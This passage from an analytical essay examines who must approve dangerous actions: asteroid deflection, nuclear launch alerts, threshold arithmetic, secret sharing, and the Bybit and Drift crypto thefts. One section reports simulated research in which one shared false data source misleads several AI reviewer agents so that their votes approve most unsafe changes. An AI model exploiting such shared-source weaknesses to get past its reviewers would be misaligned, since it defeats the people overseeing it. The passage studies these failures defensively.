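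Waiting was plainly right in this case, and the warning system worked well, but the alert did not test whether governments could agree on a mission. It easily could have, because from spring 2025 the asteroid was too faint for any telescope except Webb, as Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals* explains. If the odds had still been 3% when it faded, governments might have had to choose between launching a mission that was probably unnecessary and waiting, which would have lost them years of an eight-year warning.

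SMPAG practised the next step in an exercise for the 2025 Planetary Defense Conference. NASA and the Italian Space Agency proposed responses to an imaginary asteroid, the group drafted recommendations, and its lawyers examined the legal questions. But the group's real meeting in October 2025 took place during a US government shutdown, and SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) does not list NASA among the agencies represented. Any decision that required the consent of every major space agency would have stalled that week.

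The law does not settle the matter either. Johnson finds no clear international duty to warn other countries about an asteroid or to protect them from it. A state that tried to help might have to pay for damage if its mission went wrong, though Johnson doubts that anyone would apply the rules so rigidly. No treaty expressly requires a state to get other countries' consent before it pushes an asteroid with an ordinary spacecraft.

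Treaties ban states from stationing nuclear weapons in space or exploding them there. *Planetary Defense* (2018), a law article, considers several ways around these bans, including authorisation by the UN Security Council and a plea of necessity. Authorisation would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. A plea of necessity would let one state act first and defend its decision afterwards.

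Domínguez-Expósito (2025), in *Las técnicas de defensa planetaria a la luz del derecho internacional*, wants the Security Council to take the lead. Open Forum's *Planet wars* would give sole legal authority to a consortium of leading states. Either would be a form of distributed authorization, but the countries most at risk might have no vote. Too weak a push could move the asteroid's impact from one country to another, so people under the new path have as strong a claim to be consulted as those under the old one. With decades of warning, there would be time to include them.

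### Taking missiles off alert

Thousands of nuclear weapons already exist, so the more immediate proposal is to remove the need for haste. The president's power to order a launch alone is easiest to defend when enemy missiles are on their way, and much of the hurry comes from the country's own land-based missiles. Their silos are fixed targets, so the president may feel forced to launch the missiles before an incoming strike destroys them, which is called "launch on warning".

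Blair and Perry, who both believe the United States could absorb an attack and retaliate later, would give up this option. Knight-Boyle reports that Perry and Tom Collina, who wrote *The Button* together, would also take the land-based missiles off alert, so that crews could no longer fire them within minutes. They argue that retaliation does not have to be immediate to deter an attack, since an enemy would still expect it.

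A president could reverse a decision to end launch on warning in the middle of a crisis, because it is only a change of policy. Taking missiles off alert is a physical change, such as storing the warheads separately, so an order alone cannot reverse it.

Either measure deals with false alarms better than a second approver would. Suppose a false warning has a 10% chance of persuading the president to launch, and a second official looking at the same screens would agree nine times out of ten. Requiring both to approve reduces the chance of a mistaken launch only to 9%. A president who waits to see whether any warheads land would learn that the warning was false before launching.

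New weapons make early warnings even harder to interpret. Knight-Boyle notes that some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and warning systems cannot detect which one is on board. They probably could not predict a hypersonic glider's target either, because the glider can change course in flight.

Greg Weaver, the former nuclear planner, gave Knight-Boyle two objections to taking missiles off alert. The technical one is that the Minuteman missile's guidance system is meant to run all the time, and it often fails to restart properly after crews switch it off for maintenance. After a general shutdown, nobody would know how many missiles would work again or how soon. This is a good reason not to switch off the guidance systems, but it does not apply to a change of policy or to any method that leaves them running. Engineers could also design a replacement missile to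 restart reliably.

Weaver also objects that if the United States and Russia had both taken their missiles off alert, each would race to get them ready again in a crisis, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike before the other caught up. He thinks keeping them all on alert is more stable.

This objection is weaker if each side has enough submarines hidden at sea to retaliate, because striking first would then achieve little. Weaver himself relies on such forces when he defends launch on warning. He says it matters only in a massive surprise attack, because in a crisis the United States would send out more submarines and put its bombers on alert, so losing the land-based missiles would hurt much less. If that is true, an enemy would also gain less by winning the race. The danger is greater for a country that depends more heavily on land-based missiles, as Russia does. Knight-Boyle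 adds that an enemy might see the extra submarines and bombers as preparation for an attack, and that a higher state of alert brings its own risk of accidents.

Feaver would remove the deadline in another way, by building missile defences good enough to stop an attack and give the president time to think. Stopping a large attack would be very hard. The defences could also start an arms race, since an enemy can respond by building more missiles. Russia and China already blame American defences for some of their new weapons.

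Ending launch on warning by policy is the most practical of these options because it does not depend on restarting old equipment or on Russia's agreement. But it requires that enough weapons, communications and people with authority survive an attack, so it would be a poor choice for a country that could not count on that.

### What would still need approval

Giving up a power can replace distributed authorization as long as rebuilding the power is slow and visible. If nobody keeps nuclear devices ready for deflecting asteroids, a government that wanted to use one would first have to build it and prepare a mission, which would give others time to object. Abolishing nuclear weapons would work the same way only if inspectors could find a hidden stockpile. Otherwise, a single state that cheated would hold a power no other state could match.

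Removing the deadline doesn't change who holds the power. A president who could not launch on warning could still order a first strike alone, and submarines could carry it out even if every land-based missile were off alert. Requiring a second approver for a first strike would be just as useful as before.

The extra time would make joint approval of retaliation more workable but would not guarantee that it was possible. The president and the other approvers could talk for as long as they liked after a false alarm, but a real attack might leave some of them dead or out of reach, so the rule would still need a fallback.

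Comets from the outer solar system are the hardest case for this position. Sagan and Ostro estimated that comets might account for up to a quarter of the serious impact hazard, and that one might give only a few months' warning. That is too late to start building a defence. They thought an adequate system was unaffordable and would create even less acceptable risks, and they hoped distant detectors would one day give more warning. Until then, anyone who wants protection from such a comet would have to keep the equipment ready and decide in advance who may use it.

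## What extra approvers do to capture, refusal and delay

Anyone who keeps dangerous equipment ready for an emergency has to decide in advance how many people must agree before someone can use it. That number affects how easily an attacker could capture the system, how often a needed action would fail because too few people approved it, and how long approval would take. We can estimate all three roughly with simple probability.

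### Capture and refusal

Suppose a system has five approvers. Each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, meaning they would approve whatever an attacker asked, and a 20% chance of being unreachable when an action is needed. Assume for now that whether one approver is corrupt or unreachable doesn't change the odds for the others, and that honest approvers judge correctly when reachable.

A false authorization requires at least k of the n approvers to be corrupt. If c is the chance that any one of them is corrupt, the probability is

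A(k) = Σ C(n, j) × c^j × (1 − c)^(n − j), for j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. A false refusal happens when fewer than k approvers are reachable. If u is the chance that any one of them is unreachable, the probability is

R(k) = Σ C(n, j) × (1 − u)^j × u^(n − j), for j from 0 to k − 1.

Under a three-of-five rule, the chance of capture is therefore

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12%,

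and the chance of a false refusal is

0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ ≈ 0.058, or about 5.8%.

The table gives the results for every threshold. Its last column shows how many times worse a capture would have to be than a refusal for that threshold to be the best choice.

| Approvals needed | Capture | False refusal | Best if capture is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.03% | less than 0.03 |
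| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0.03 to 2.4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 5.8% | 2.4 to 182 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 26% | 182 to 13,800 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 67% | more than 13,800 |

The first few approvals provide most of the protection against capture. Requiring two approvals instead of one cuts the risk of capture by a factor of ten and adds less than one percentage point to the risk of refusal. Requiring five instead of three lowers the risk of capture by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and the system then fails two times out of three when someone needs it.

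These figures make high thresholds look slightly better than they are, because a corrupt approver might also sabotage the system by withholding consent. If every corrupt approver did so, the chance of a false refusal under three-of-five would rise from 5.8% to 9.3%.

Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, studies this double harm in digital money, which an owner can lock with several cryptographic keys. A thief who steals a key gains it and deprives the owner of it. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and nothing else can go wrong. A single key then fails 5% of the time. With two keys, one theft locks the owner out if both keys are required, or lets the thief in if either is enough, so both arrangements fail about 10% of the time. An arrangement that requires any two of three keys fails only 0.7% of the time, and Eyal finds it the best way to use three keys in many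 realistic settings. Adding a fourth key would not improve on this if theft were the only risk.

### Choosing a threshold

If a capture and a refusal are equally bad, the best threshold is two-of-five, which has the lowest total chance of error, at 2.9% compared with 5.9% for three-of-five. If a capture is a hundred times worse than a refusal, three-of-five is best. Counting a refusal as 1 and a capture as 100, the expected harm is 2.27 under two-of-five, 0.17 under three-of-five and 0.27 under four-of-five.

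The limits in the table's last column come from comparing how often a higher threshold prevents a capture with how often it causes a refusal. Raising the threshold from two to three changes the outcome only when exactly two approvers would have said yes. Exactly two are corrupt 2.1% of the time, and exactly two are reachable 5.1% of the time. The higher threshold is therefore worthwhile if a capture is more than 5.1 ÷ 2.1, or about 2.4, times as bad as a refusal.

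Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derive this condition for any committee that has to accept good proposals and reject bad ones. They weight each error by how often that kind of proposal arises and how much is at stake. If needed actions come up 100 times as often as attacks, a capture has to be 10,000 times as harmful as a refusal to get a weight of 100. People who argue only from the harm of misuse therefore leave out how rare attacks are compared with needed actions.

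Nobody can estimate such a weight precisely, but three-of-five remains the best choice for any weight between 2.4 and 182. Two people could therefore disagree about the stakes by a factor of fifty and still choose the same rule. The example also helps explain why American land-based missiles launch on a two-of-five vote, since a designer who feared refusal about as much as misuse would choose that threshold.

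Sah and Stiglitz show that a simple majority is best when the stakes on each side balance and each member is as likely to reject a good proposal as to accept a bad one. In the five-approver example, members fail to approve a needed action four times as often as they approve a harmful one, so equal weights favour a threshold below a majority.

### Adding people and adding approvals

Extra approvers raise the risk of refusal only if the rule also requires more approvals. If the number of required approvals stays the same, each additional approver makes refusal less likely and capture more likely. Having a larger group and requiring somewhat more approvals can reduce both risks.

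| Rule | Capture | False refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.47% |
| 4 of 9 | 0.06% | 0.31% |

The three-of-seven rule, which the internet's root key ceremony uses, gives up a little security for a large gain in availability. Four-of-nine is both more secure and more available than three-of-five. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a committee could in principle become almost infallible by adding members indefinitely, as long as the required share of votes stays between each member's chance of approving a bad proposal and their chance of approving a good one. In the example, any share between 5% and 80% would work. Real organisations stop much earlier because each additional member takes time and money, and it may be hard to find nine people as trustworthy as the best five.

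Making approvers easier to reach supports a higher threshold. If each one were reachable 90% of the time instead of 80%, three-of-five would be the best rule even if capture and refusal were equally bad. Making approvers harder to corrupt weakens the case for a higher threshold, because a low one becomes safer. If each approver's chance of corruption were halved to 2.5%, a capture would have to be 8.8 times as bad as a refusal, instead of 2.4 times, to justify three-of-five.

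*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that better protection for each key justifies a higher threshold. The disagreement comes from its assumption that an attacker's chance of success is 1 − (b/2)τ², where τ is the threshold expressed as a fraction and b is larger when security is better. Under this formula, improving security barely reduces the attacker's chance at a low threshold and reduces it most at a high one. For a fixed group of people, the binomial formula seems the better guide, because an approver who refuses bribes protects the system even when one approval is enough.

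Ray and Saraswathi also allow the threshold to change over time. Owners gradually lose keys, so the threshold should usually fall, but it should rise if attackers are gaining access much faster than owners are losing it. A body that appoints approvers for decades similarly loses them to death and retirement, though it can appoint replacements.

### One cause that affects everyone

Independence is the weakest assumption in this arithmetic. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a common cause that corrupts all five approvers at once, such as a forged intelligence report that convinces everyone. The chance of capture becomes

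0.01 + 0.99 × A(k).

If the same report can fool every approver, the chance of capture under a three-of-five rule rises from 0.12% to 1.11%. Requiring all five approvals lowers it only to just above 1%, and no threshold can bring it below 1%, however many approvers there are.

The common cause hardly affects which threshold is best, since it adds the same risk to every threshold. But under three-of-five, halving the chance of the common cause would reduce the total risk of capture from 1.11% to 0.62%, while halving each approver's own chance of corruption would reduce it only to 1.01%.

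Availability has a similar limit. If a network failure has a 1% chance of cutting off every approver, the risk of refusal under two-of-five rises from 0.7% to 1.7%. Lowering the threshold further cannot bring that risk below 1%; only a fallback could.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, examine faults shared by AI agents that vote on risky changes to computer systems, such as deleting a database. They count the fewest faults that could together reach enough approvers to authorise an action. Under a three-of-five rule, that number is one if a single out-of-date data feed reaches three approvers. They prove that it can remain one however many approvers are added, because a single fault can reach all of them.

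*Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) gives a smaller example. Approvers A and B rely on one source, C relies on another, and any two of the three can authorise an action. A single fault in the source A and B share is enough to cause a false authorization. Adding a fourth approver, D, with a separate source does not help if two approvals are still enough, because A and B can still authorise the action together.

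Suppose that each source has a 5% chance of being false, and that a false source always misleads everyone who relies on it. If A, B and C had separate sources, the two-of-three rule would fail 0.7% of the time. Because A and B share a source, it fails 5% of the time. Adding D while still requiring two approvals raises this to 5.2%, because C and D might both be misled. Requiring three of the four reduces it to 0.5%, because A and B would then need approval from C or D, who use different sources.

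Voting can even make a shared fault more dangerous. He and Yu calculate that a fault with a 94% chance of misleading each reviewer gets past a two-of-three vote 99% of the time and a four-of-seven vote 99.96% of the time. A majority vote corrects occasional mistakes, but it makes a wrong answer more likely when most members are likely to be wrong.

He and Yu simulated two ways of making three reviewers different. When all three relied on the same false evidence, a two-of-three vote approved 97.3% of unsafe changes. Labelling the reviewers as different AI models lowered this only to 96.8%, while keeping the same model but giving each reviewer separate evidence lowered it to 6.7%. He and Yu programmed the error rates into the simulation, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not measure how real AI models behave. The simulation also left out faults common to one type of model, which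 would have made using the same model three times look worse.

A system can check whether approvals share a source before it accepts them. In another set of simulated tests, He and Yu gave a prototype three approvals that all depended on one faulty source. The prototype rejected all 30 harmful actions with the check on and allowed all 30 with it off. But He and Yu had specified in advance which sources were shared, and identifying them is the hard part in practice.

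### How long approval takes

Getting several approvals can be quicker than waiting for one named person. Suppose that someone contacts all five approvers at once, and that their reply times are independent and exponentially distributed, with a mean of ten minutes. This means that an approver who has not yet replied is equally likely to reply in the next minute, however long they have taken.

With five people still to reply, the first answer arrives after an average of 10/5, or two, minutes. Four people then remain, so the next answer takes another 10/4 minutes, and so on. The average wait for the k-th reply from n people is

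10 × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)) minutes.

The average wait for three-of-five approval is 10 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3), or 7.8 minutes, which is less than the ten-minute average for one named person. Two-of-five takes 4.5 minutes on average, four-of-five takes 12.8, and five-of-five takes 22.8 because even the slowest person must approve.

The advantage comes entirely from variation between people. If everyone took exactly ten minutes, approval would take ten minutes at any threshold. The comparison also depends on which alternative is used. A rule that lets any one of the five approve would take only two minutes on average, but it has a 22.6% chance of capture.

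In an emergency, the chance of missing the deadline matters more than the average. With 20 minutes available, one named person fails to reply in time 14% of the time, while three-of-five fails only 2% of the time. Blair thinks a US president would have at most six minutes to decide on a nuclear launch. With that deadline, the named person fails 55% of the time and three-of-five fails 59% of the time. Three-of-five is more reliable only when the deadline is longer than 6.9 minutes, the point at which each approver has an even chance of having replied. Two-of-five would miss the six-minute deadline 25% of the time.

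This calculation assumes that everyone replies eventually. If each approver also has a 20% chance of being unreachable, a three-of-five rule misses a 20-minute deadline 17% of the time, and a single named approver misses it 31% of the time.

It also leaves out deliberation. If the approvers have to hold a ten-minute discussion once three of them have joined, the average wait rises to 17.8 minutes. Sah and Stiglitz note that communication time adds up quickly. If five members each need two minutes to tell the whole group what they know, the total is ten minutes, but if each tells every other member separately, it is 40.

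The model also does not allow for contested evidence. Approvers who are all waiting for the same radar to confirm an attack will tend to reply together, and contacting more people will not speed up the confirmation. Some may refuse at first and change their minds later. The approvers who answer soonest may also have thought least about the request, so a rule that acts on the first three approvals could favour haste. The 7.8 minutes is best understood as the time needed to collect yes-or-no answers from people who already have what they need to decide.

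### Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies

Approvers can also answer one after another. Sah and Stiglitz compare a committee, whose members all evaluate a proposal at once, with two kinds of organisation that work in sequence. In a hierarchy, each level sees only what the level below has approved, so a proposal needs every level's approval. In a polyarchy, a proposal needs only one approval, so it goes from one unit to the next until one approves it.

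A five-level hierarchy therefore makes the same errors as a five-of-five committee, and a five-unit polyarchy makes the same errors as a one-of-five committee, the situation behind the unilateralist's curse. They differ in how many evaluations they need. Suppose each person approves 80% of good proposals and 5% of harmful ones. A committee of five always makes five evaluations. A hierarchy makes an average of 3.4 for a good proposal but only about 1.05 for a harmful one, since the first level nearly always rejects it. A polyarchy averages 1.25 for a good proposal and 4.5 for a harmful one, since a rejected proposal goes on to the next unit.

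A hierarchy suits an organisation that receives mostly bad proposals and has plenty of time, but it is a poor choice in an emergency. If each level takes an average of ten minutes, five levels take an average of 50 minutes to approve an action, compared with 22.8 minutes when all five people consider it at once. A polyarchy takes little effort and is often quick, but Sah and Stiglitz find that it compares well only when most proposals are good or a bad one does little harm, and neither is true of requests to launch a weapon.

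More complicated structures can do better than any of these. Sah and Stiglitz observe that a committee split into two subcommittees, each with its own threshold, can always match a simple committee and sometimes beat it, because the simple committee is a special case of the split one. They suggest that simple structures may still be common because they cope better when circumstances change.

Their results depend on the assumptions that everyone wants the same outcome and is equally good at judging proposals, that mistakes are independent, and that members communicate only a yes or a no. They also depend on members voting honestly, but this is less restrictive than it looks, because Sah and Stiglitz show that someone who approves more than half of good proposals and less than half of bad ones does best to follow their own judgement, whatever the others do.

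They also treat each person's error rate as fixed, although they recognised in an earlier article, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), that an organisation's structure can change the errors people make. If approvers became careless because they expected others to catch their mistakes, the real risks would be higher than those calculated from these formulas.

### A supermajority rule for geoengineering

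The formulas so far assume that everyone wants the same outcome. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) derives its voting rule for the free-driver problem, in which countries want different amounts of cooling.

Each country in his model has a preferred amount of cooling. Every unit above that amount costs each of its citizens λ, and every unit below it costs them 1 − λ. If too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, λ is 3/4. Let y be the actual amount of cooling and F(y) the share of the world's people who want that amount or less. A small increase harms those people by λ each and benefits everyone else by 1 − λ each. It therefore reduces the world's total loss when

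(1 − λ) × (1 − F(y)) > λ × F(y),

which simplifies to

1 − F(y) > λ.

The left side is the share of people who want more cooling. An increase is worthwhile only if more than three-quarters of people want it, and by the same reasoning a reduction is worthwhile if more than one-quarter want less cooling. Weitzman proposes an international assembly that would use these thresholds and give each country votes in proportion to its population.

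Suppose ten countries of equal size want 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 units of cooling. If any country could act alone, the result would be 9 units. A majority vote would produce 4 or 5. Weitzman's rule would produce 2, because eight countries support raising the level from 1 to 2 but only seven support raising it to 3. The total loss is 9.25 with 2 units, 11.25 with no cooling and 33.75 with 9 units. On these assumptions, a complete ban on cooling would be slightly too strict but far better than letting any country act alone.

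The low threshold for reductions is essential. If the assembly needed a three-quarters vote to change the level in either direction, any level from 2 to 7 would be stable, and the world might be stuck with its starting level.

A threshold from one of these models cannot simply be applied to the other. If overdoing something were a hundred times as bad as underdoing it, Weitzman's formula would require 99% support, but the same weight in the five-approver example requires only three votes out of five. Weitzman's threshold is higher because each vote in his model represents an interest, and outvoting people harms them. The five approvers' votes are evidence about a question with a right answer, and three independent approvals are already strong evidence.

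Weitzman admits that his assumptions are very restrictive. The model assumes that each unit of too much or too little cooling harms all countries equally, however far the actual level is from the one they want. It also ignores how fast the level changes, which is a serious gap because a quarter of the votes could suddenly stop a programme that had been offsetting decades of warming. A limit on how fast cooling can be reduced would prevent this.

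He calls the proposal almost surely naive and has no good answer to why countries would agree to be bound by it. The voting weights could be another obstacle. India and China together have about a third of the world's population, so under his rule they could block any increase and order a reduction without anyone else's support.

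## Whether one actor can still obtain all the approvals

A threshold protects a shared system only if no one can supply several of the approvals alone. A thief with three stolen keys can satisfy a three-of-five rule, and so can an administrator who is able to reset three approvers' passwords. In both cases the system counts three approvers, although one person made the decision.

### How a system counts approvals

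The simplest method uses separate physical keys. Two people each hold the key to one of two locks on a box, or each turn a switch that the other cannot reach. This needs no software, but the locksmith may have kept a spare key. Whoever controls the building can also break in eventually, as a locksmith did for the root key's operators in 2020, so a good lock mainly delays a break-in and leaves evidence of it.

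Cryptographers can divide a secret instead. Adi Shamir published the standard method, secret sharing, in 1979. For a two-of-three rule, it works because it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 5. Someone picks a slope at random, say 3, which gives the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 17).

"Modulo 17" means that the numbers wrap round after 16, like the hours on a clock. The three members receive 8, 11 and 14, which are the line's values at 1, 2 and 3. Any two of them can find the secret. For example, the first and third members calculate the slope as (14 − 8) ÷ (3 − 1) = 3 and follow the line back to zero, where its value is the secret, 8 − 3 = 5.

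One share reveals nothing about the secret. A member who knows only that the line's value at 1 is 8 cannot rule out any secret from 0 to 16, because exactly one slope fits each. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8, and if it were 12, the slope would be 13. The numbers must wrap around after 16 because, with ordinary positive numbers, a share of 8 would show that the secret was less than 8. A three-of-n rule uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. Higher thresholds use more complicated curves. Real systems use a number with about 77 digits instead of 17.

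The person who chose the line, called the dealer, knows the secret from the start. Whoever later combines two shares learns it too. Either could keep a copy and act alone.

The members can avoid a dealer if each makes up a line. Suppose they choose 2 + 4x, 9 + x and 11 + 15x. Each member sends every other member the line's value at the recipient's position, then adds up the three values for their own position. The first member gets 6 + 10 + 9 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17, and the other two get 11 and 14. These are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 5 + 3x modulo 17, but this time nobody has seen the number 5.

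They can also replace the shares without changing the secret by adding a line that equals zero at x = 0, such as 6x. The shares become 14, 6 and 15. A thief who had stolen the first member's old share and the second member's new one would calculate the wrong secret, 10.

Threshold signatures let members sign without combining their shares of a secret key. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Each member uses a share of the key to calculate part of a signature, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature. But the members may still use the same software. On 21 November 2026 a thief took about $12.6 million from Chainflip, a digital currency service that divides its vault keys among its validators' computers. According to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, the company blames a flaw in another supplier's networking software, which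 let the attacker run programs on validators' machines and extract their key shares without having to persuade each validator to sign.

In a multi-signature account, each approver has their own complete key, and a program releases the money once it counts enough valid signatures. The record shows who approved. But a stolen key works until its owner replaces it, and anyone who can change the program can change how it counts signatures.

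A hardware security module can also count the approvals. It holds one master key, checks each approver's signature, and signs the transaction when enough of them have signed. The whole master key is then in one device, and whoever can update the device's software may be able to make it sign without any approvals.

Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, warns that the choice between these methods will soon get harder. A US executive order of June 2026 requires the government's most important systems to adopt, by the end of 2031, signatures that can withstand quantum computers. One approved family of such signatures has no practical threshold version. Porechna, who works for a company in this field, proposes supplementing the approvers' ordinary signatures with a separate seal made from shared secrets. A thief who stole enough signing keys would still lack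 the shares needed to make the seal.

Counting approvals is fairly dependable. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (Nazir, Rehmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that released medical data only when a majority of physically separate computers approved. False approvals from fewer computers than the rule required never released any data, and the system refused requests when too few computers were reachable. An attacker would therefore do better to look for one party who controls several approvers, or for a way to bypass the count.

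### Who can make the action happen

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) offers a method for finding a party that can obtain all the approvals alone. All three authors work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, a security vendor that also paid for the research. Their method analyses trust domains, which are sets of people, keys and machines that one party controls or that a single compromise would expose together. Two computers in different countries belong to the same trust domain if one administrator can update both.

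The analysis has five main steps.

1. Define the action as the change that matters, such as a particular payment leaving a particular account. An approval is only a step towards it.
2. List every power that could help bring the action about. This includes powers to update software, recover accounts, replace keys, override a refusal or start a maintenance mode.
3. Assign each power to the trust domain that controls it.
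4. Work out every complete route to the action, and which trust domains each route needs.
5. Discard any group that contains a smaller group able to do the same thing.

The groups that remain are the minimal sufficient coalitions, each able to make the action happen with no member to spare. In symbols, let Req(w) be the set of trust domains that route w needs. A group X can cause the action if

Req(w) ⊆ X for at least one route w,

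and X is minimal if no smaller group inside it can also do so.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a device that signs documents. Normally, party C sends it commands and party B runs the check that accepts or refuses them, so a signature requires both. A third party, A, can install maintenance software that signs without going through the check. The minimal sufficient coalitions are therefore {B, C} and {A}. An analysis of only the normal route would miss that A can produce a signature alone.

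Powers to recover keys, update software or override approvals count even if nobody has ever used them. They usually exist for good reasons, since approvers lose their keys and software needs repairs. But someone who can give an approver a new key can also give that key to someone else.

In another of their cases, a company requires two of three managers to approve a payment. If one party controls account recovery for all three managers, it can reset two accounts and approve the payment in both names. The software still enforces the two-of-three rule correctly, but the minimal sufficient coalition has one member. If the managers control their own credentials and a separate party releases the money, each minimal coalition consists of two managers and the releasing party. This second arrangement makes two changes, but independent account recovery alone would restore the need for two managers.

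Shared recovery can leave a company worse off than trusting one person. Suppose each manager has a 5% chance of being corrupt, as does whoever runs account recovery. With independent accounts, the two-of-three rule fails 0.7% of the time. With shared recovery, it fails 5.7% of the time, compared with 5% for a single manager whose account nobody else could reset.

The same reasoning applies to officials. The Betts-Waxman plan for nuclear first use relies on approvals from two officials the president can dismiss. If the president could install willing replacements before anyone intervened, the president would in effect control every approval. In the plan by Gronlund and colleagues, the vice president and the Speaker would count as separate trust domains because the president cannot dismiss either of them.

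### Checks that the wrong party controls

A check can fail to restrain anyone even when every route to an action passes through it. Wu and colleagues ask whether the party being restrained could change the check's rule, supply everything it accepts, switch it off, or bypass it.

The easiest risk to overlook is that one party could supply every approval. If a hardware module accepts any request with the right credentials, it will never reject a client that holds all of them, even if the module is impossible to tamper with. Adding a condition that someone else controls would allow the module to reject that client's requests.

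Control over records is a separate matter in their framework. If an administrator could act alone, delete every contrary record and decide which version of events was official, there might be no way to prove what had happened.

Wu and colleagues also analyse a signing device made by their own employer. A signature normally needs contributions from five trust domains, including a user and an online service that must each approve. But the computer that sends commands to the device can also replace the certificates the device uses to recognise those two approvals. Whoever controls that computer could forge both approvals, reducing the number of trust domains needed from five to three. The computer still cannot produce a signature alone, because two other components must process the request.

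The result is more believable because the authors are reporting a weakness in their employer's product. But the device's software is not public, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the analysis. The authors also assume that different parties control the two remaining components. If one party controlled both, two trust domains would be enough.

The method's main limitation is that it covers only the powers the analyst lists. If the analyst overlooks a maintenance password, a dangerous system could look safe. The analyst must also judge where one trust domain ends and another begins, and Wu and colleagues recommend analysing disputed cases both ways. Requiring a larger coalition is not always safer, because one false report can mislead several approvers even if nobody controls them.

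### Bybit and Drift

Two large thefts from digital currency exchanges show how attackers can get valid approvals without controlling the approvers.

In February 2025, thieves took nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit. Garcia (2026), in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*, calls it the largest crypto theft in history and attributes it to North Korea. Several people had to approve any transfer from the account. Those who approved this one reviewed it through the same web-based software, which the thieves had altered to display a routine payment. The instruction they approved gave the thieves control of the account.

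Bybit's key holders relied on a shared display, so whoever controlled it could obtain all the signatures with one deception. An analyst who listed only the key holders would have found several trust domains but missed the display.

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, had a five-member Security Council. Any two members could approve changes to how the exchange worked, and by the time of the theft no timelock delayed these changes. The table combines the accounts in BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) and Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol*.

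| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | People posing as a trading firm approach Drift's contributors at a conference. They later meet them in several countries and deposit over $1 million of their own money. |
| 23 March 2026 | Accounts linked to two council members appear on the blockchain, set up to keep signed approvals valid indefinitely. |
| 27 March | Drift replaces a council member, which cancels the approvals the attackers have collected. It also removes the council's timelock. |
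| 30 March | The attackers again have two approvals out of five. |
| 1 April | They use the approvals to take over the exchange's administration, then withdraw about $285 million in about 12 minutes. |

The two accounts differ on how the attackers got the approvals. BlockSec, a security company, concluded two days after the theft that the attackers had misled two council members about what they were signing. Nexus Mutual, which sells insurance-like cover against such losses, wrote a week later that the attackers had infected contributors' devices and used them to obtain the approvals. Both may be right, since an infected computer can display a misleading request. *Inside the $280M Drift hack*, published by Protos, reports that Drift found no evidence that anyone had stolen the secret phrases used to recover the signers' keys.

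Nexus Mutual lists several precautions and says that any one of them would have changed the outcome. The claim is convincing for a timelock of 24 to 48 hours if somebody had been watching, because the transfer of control would have been public for a day or more before it took effect. But the accounts that kept approvals valid had been visible on the blockchain for over a week, and nobody raised the alarm in time.

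The claim is weaker for a three-of-five threshold, which would have made the theft harder but might only have delayed it. The attackers had spent six months gaining people's trust, and when a change of membership cancelled their approvals, they obtained new ones within three days.

The Drift theft does not show that joint approval is useless. Four Pillars' *reflections on the drift protocol exploit* contrasts it with the theft about ten days earlier from Resolv, another digital currency project. Resolv did not require joint approval, and Nexus Mutual reports that an attacker needed only one compromised signing key to take some $23 million to $25 million.

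### Tying an approval to one exact action

An approval should be valid for only one action. Otherwise someone could get approval for a small payment and use it for a large one, or use the same approval twice.

Porechna's seal achieves this with the arithmetic of secret sharing. A computer first turns the details of the action into a number, m. The members hold shares of two secrets, k₁ and k₂, and the seal for the action is

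k₁ × m + k₂.

Suppose k₁ is 2, with shares of 6, 10 and 14, and k₂ is 5, with the same shares as before, 8, 11 and 14. All arithmetic is again modulo 17. To approve action 7, the first member calculates 6 × 7 + 8, which is 16, and the second calculates 10 × 7 + 11, which is 13. The line through these two values reaches 2 at zero. This is the correct seal, since 2 × 7 + 5 is 19, which reduces to 2. The seal for action 8 would be 4, so the approvals for action 7 cannot authorise action 8.

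The members can use each pair of secrets only once. Anyone who saw the seals for actions 7 and 8 could subtract one from the other to find that k₁ was 2, work out k₂, and then make a seal for any action. The members therefore prepare many pairs in advance and discard each one after use.

The contents of m matter as much as the arithmetic. Porechna includes the account, the type of operation and the approval policy in force, so if the policy changes, an approval given under the old one no longer matches m.

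This kind of binding would not have prevented the thefts at Bybit and Drift. The signatures already matched the instructions that the computers carried out, but the signers thought they were approving something else.

An approval can also be limited to one exact action and still give away too much. The Drift signers' approvals authorised one specific step, making a particular address the administrator. The new administrator could then accept a worthless token as security for loans, set its price and lift the withdrawal limits, all without asking the council again. A rule that ties approvals to single actions therefore needs a higher threshold and a timelock for any transfer of general powers. It is safer still to divide the powers so that no single administrator can both accept a new asset and raise the withdrawal limits.

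### Making approvals expire

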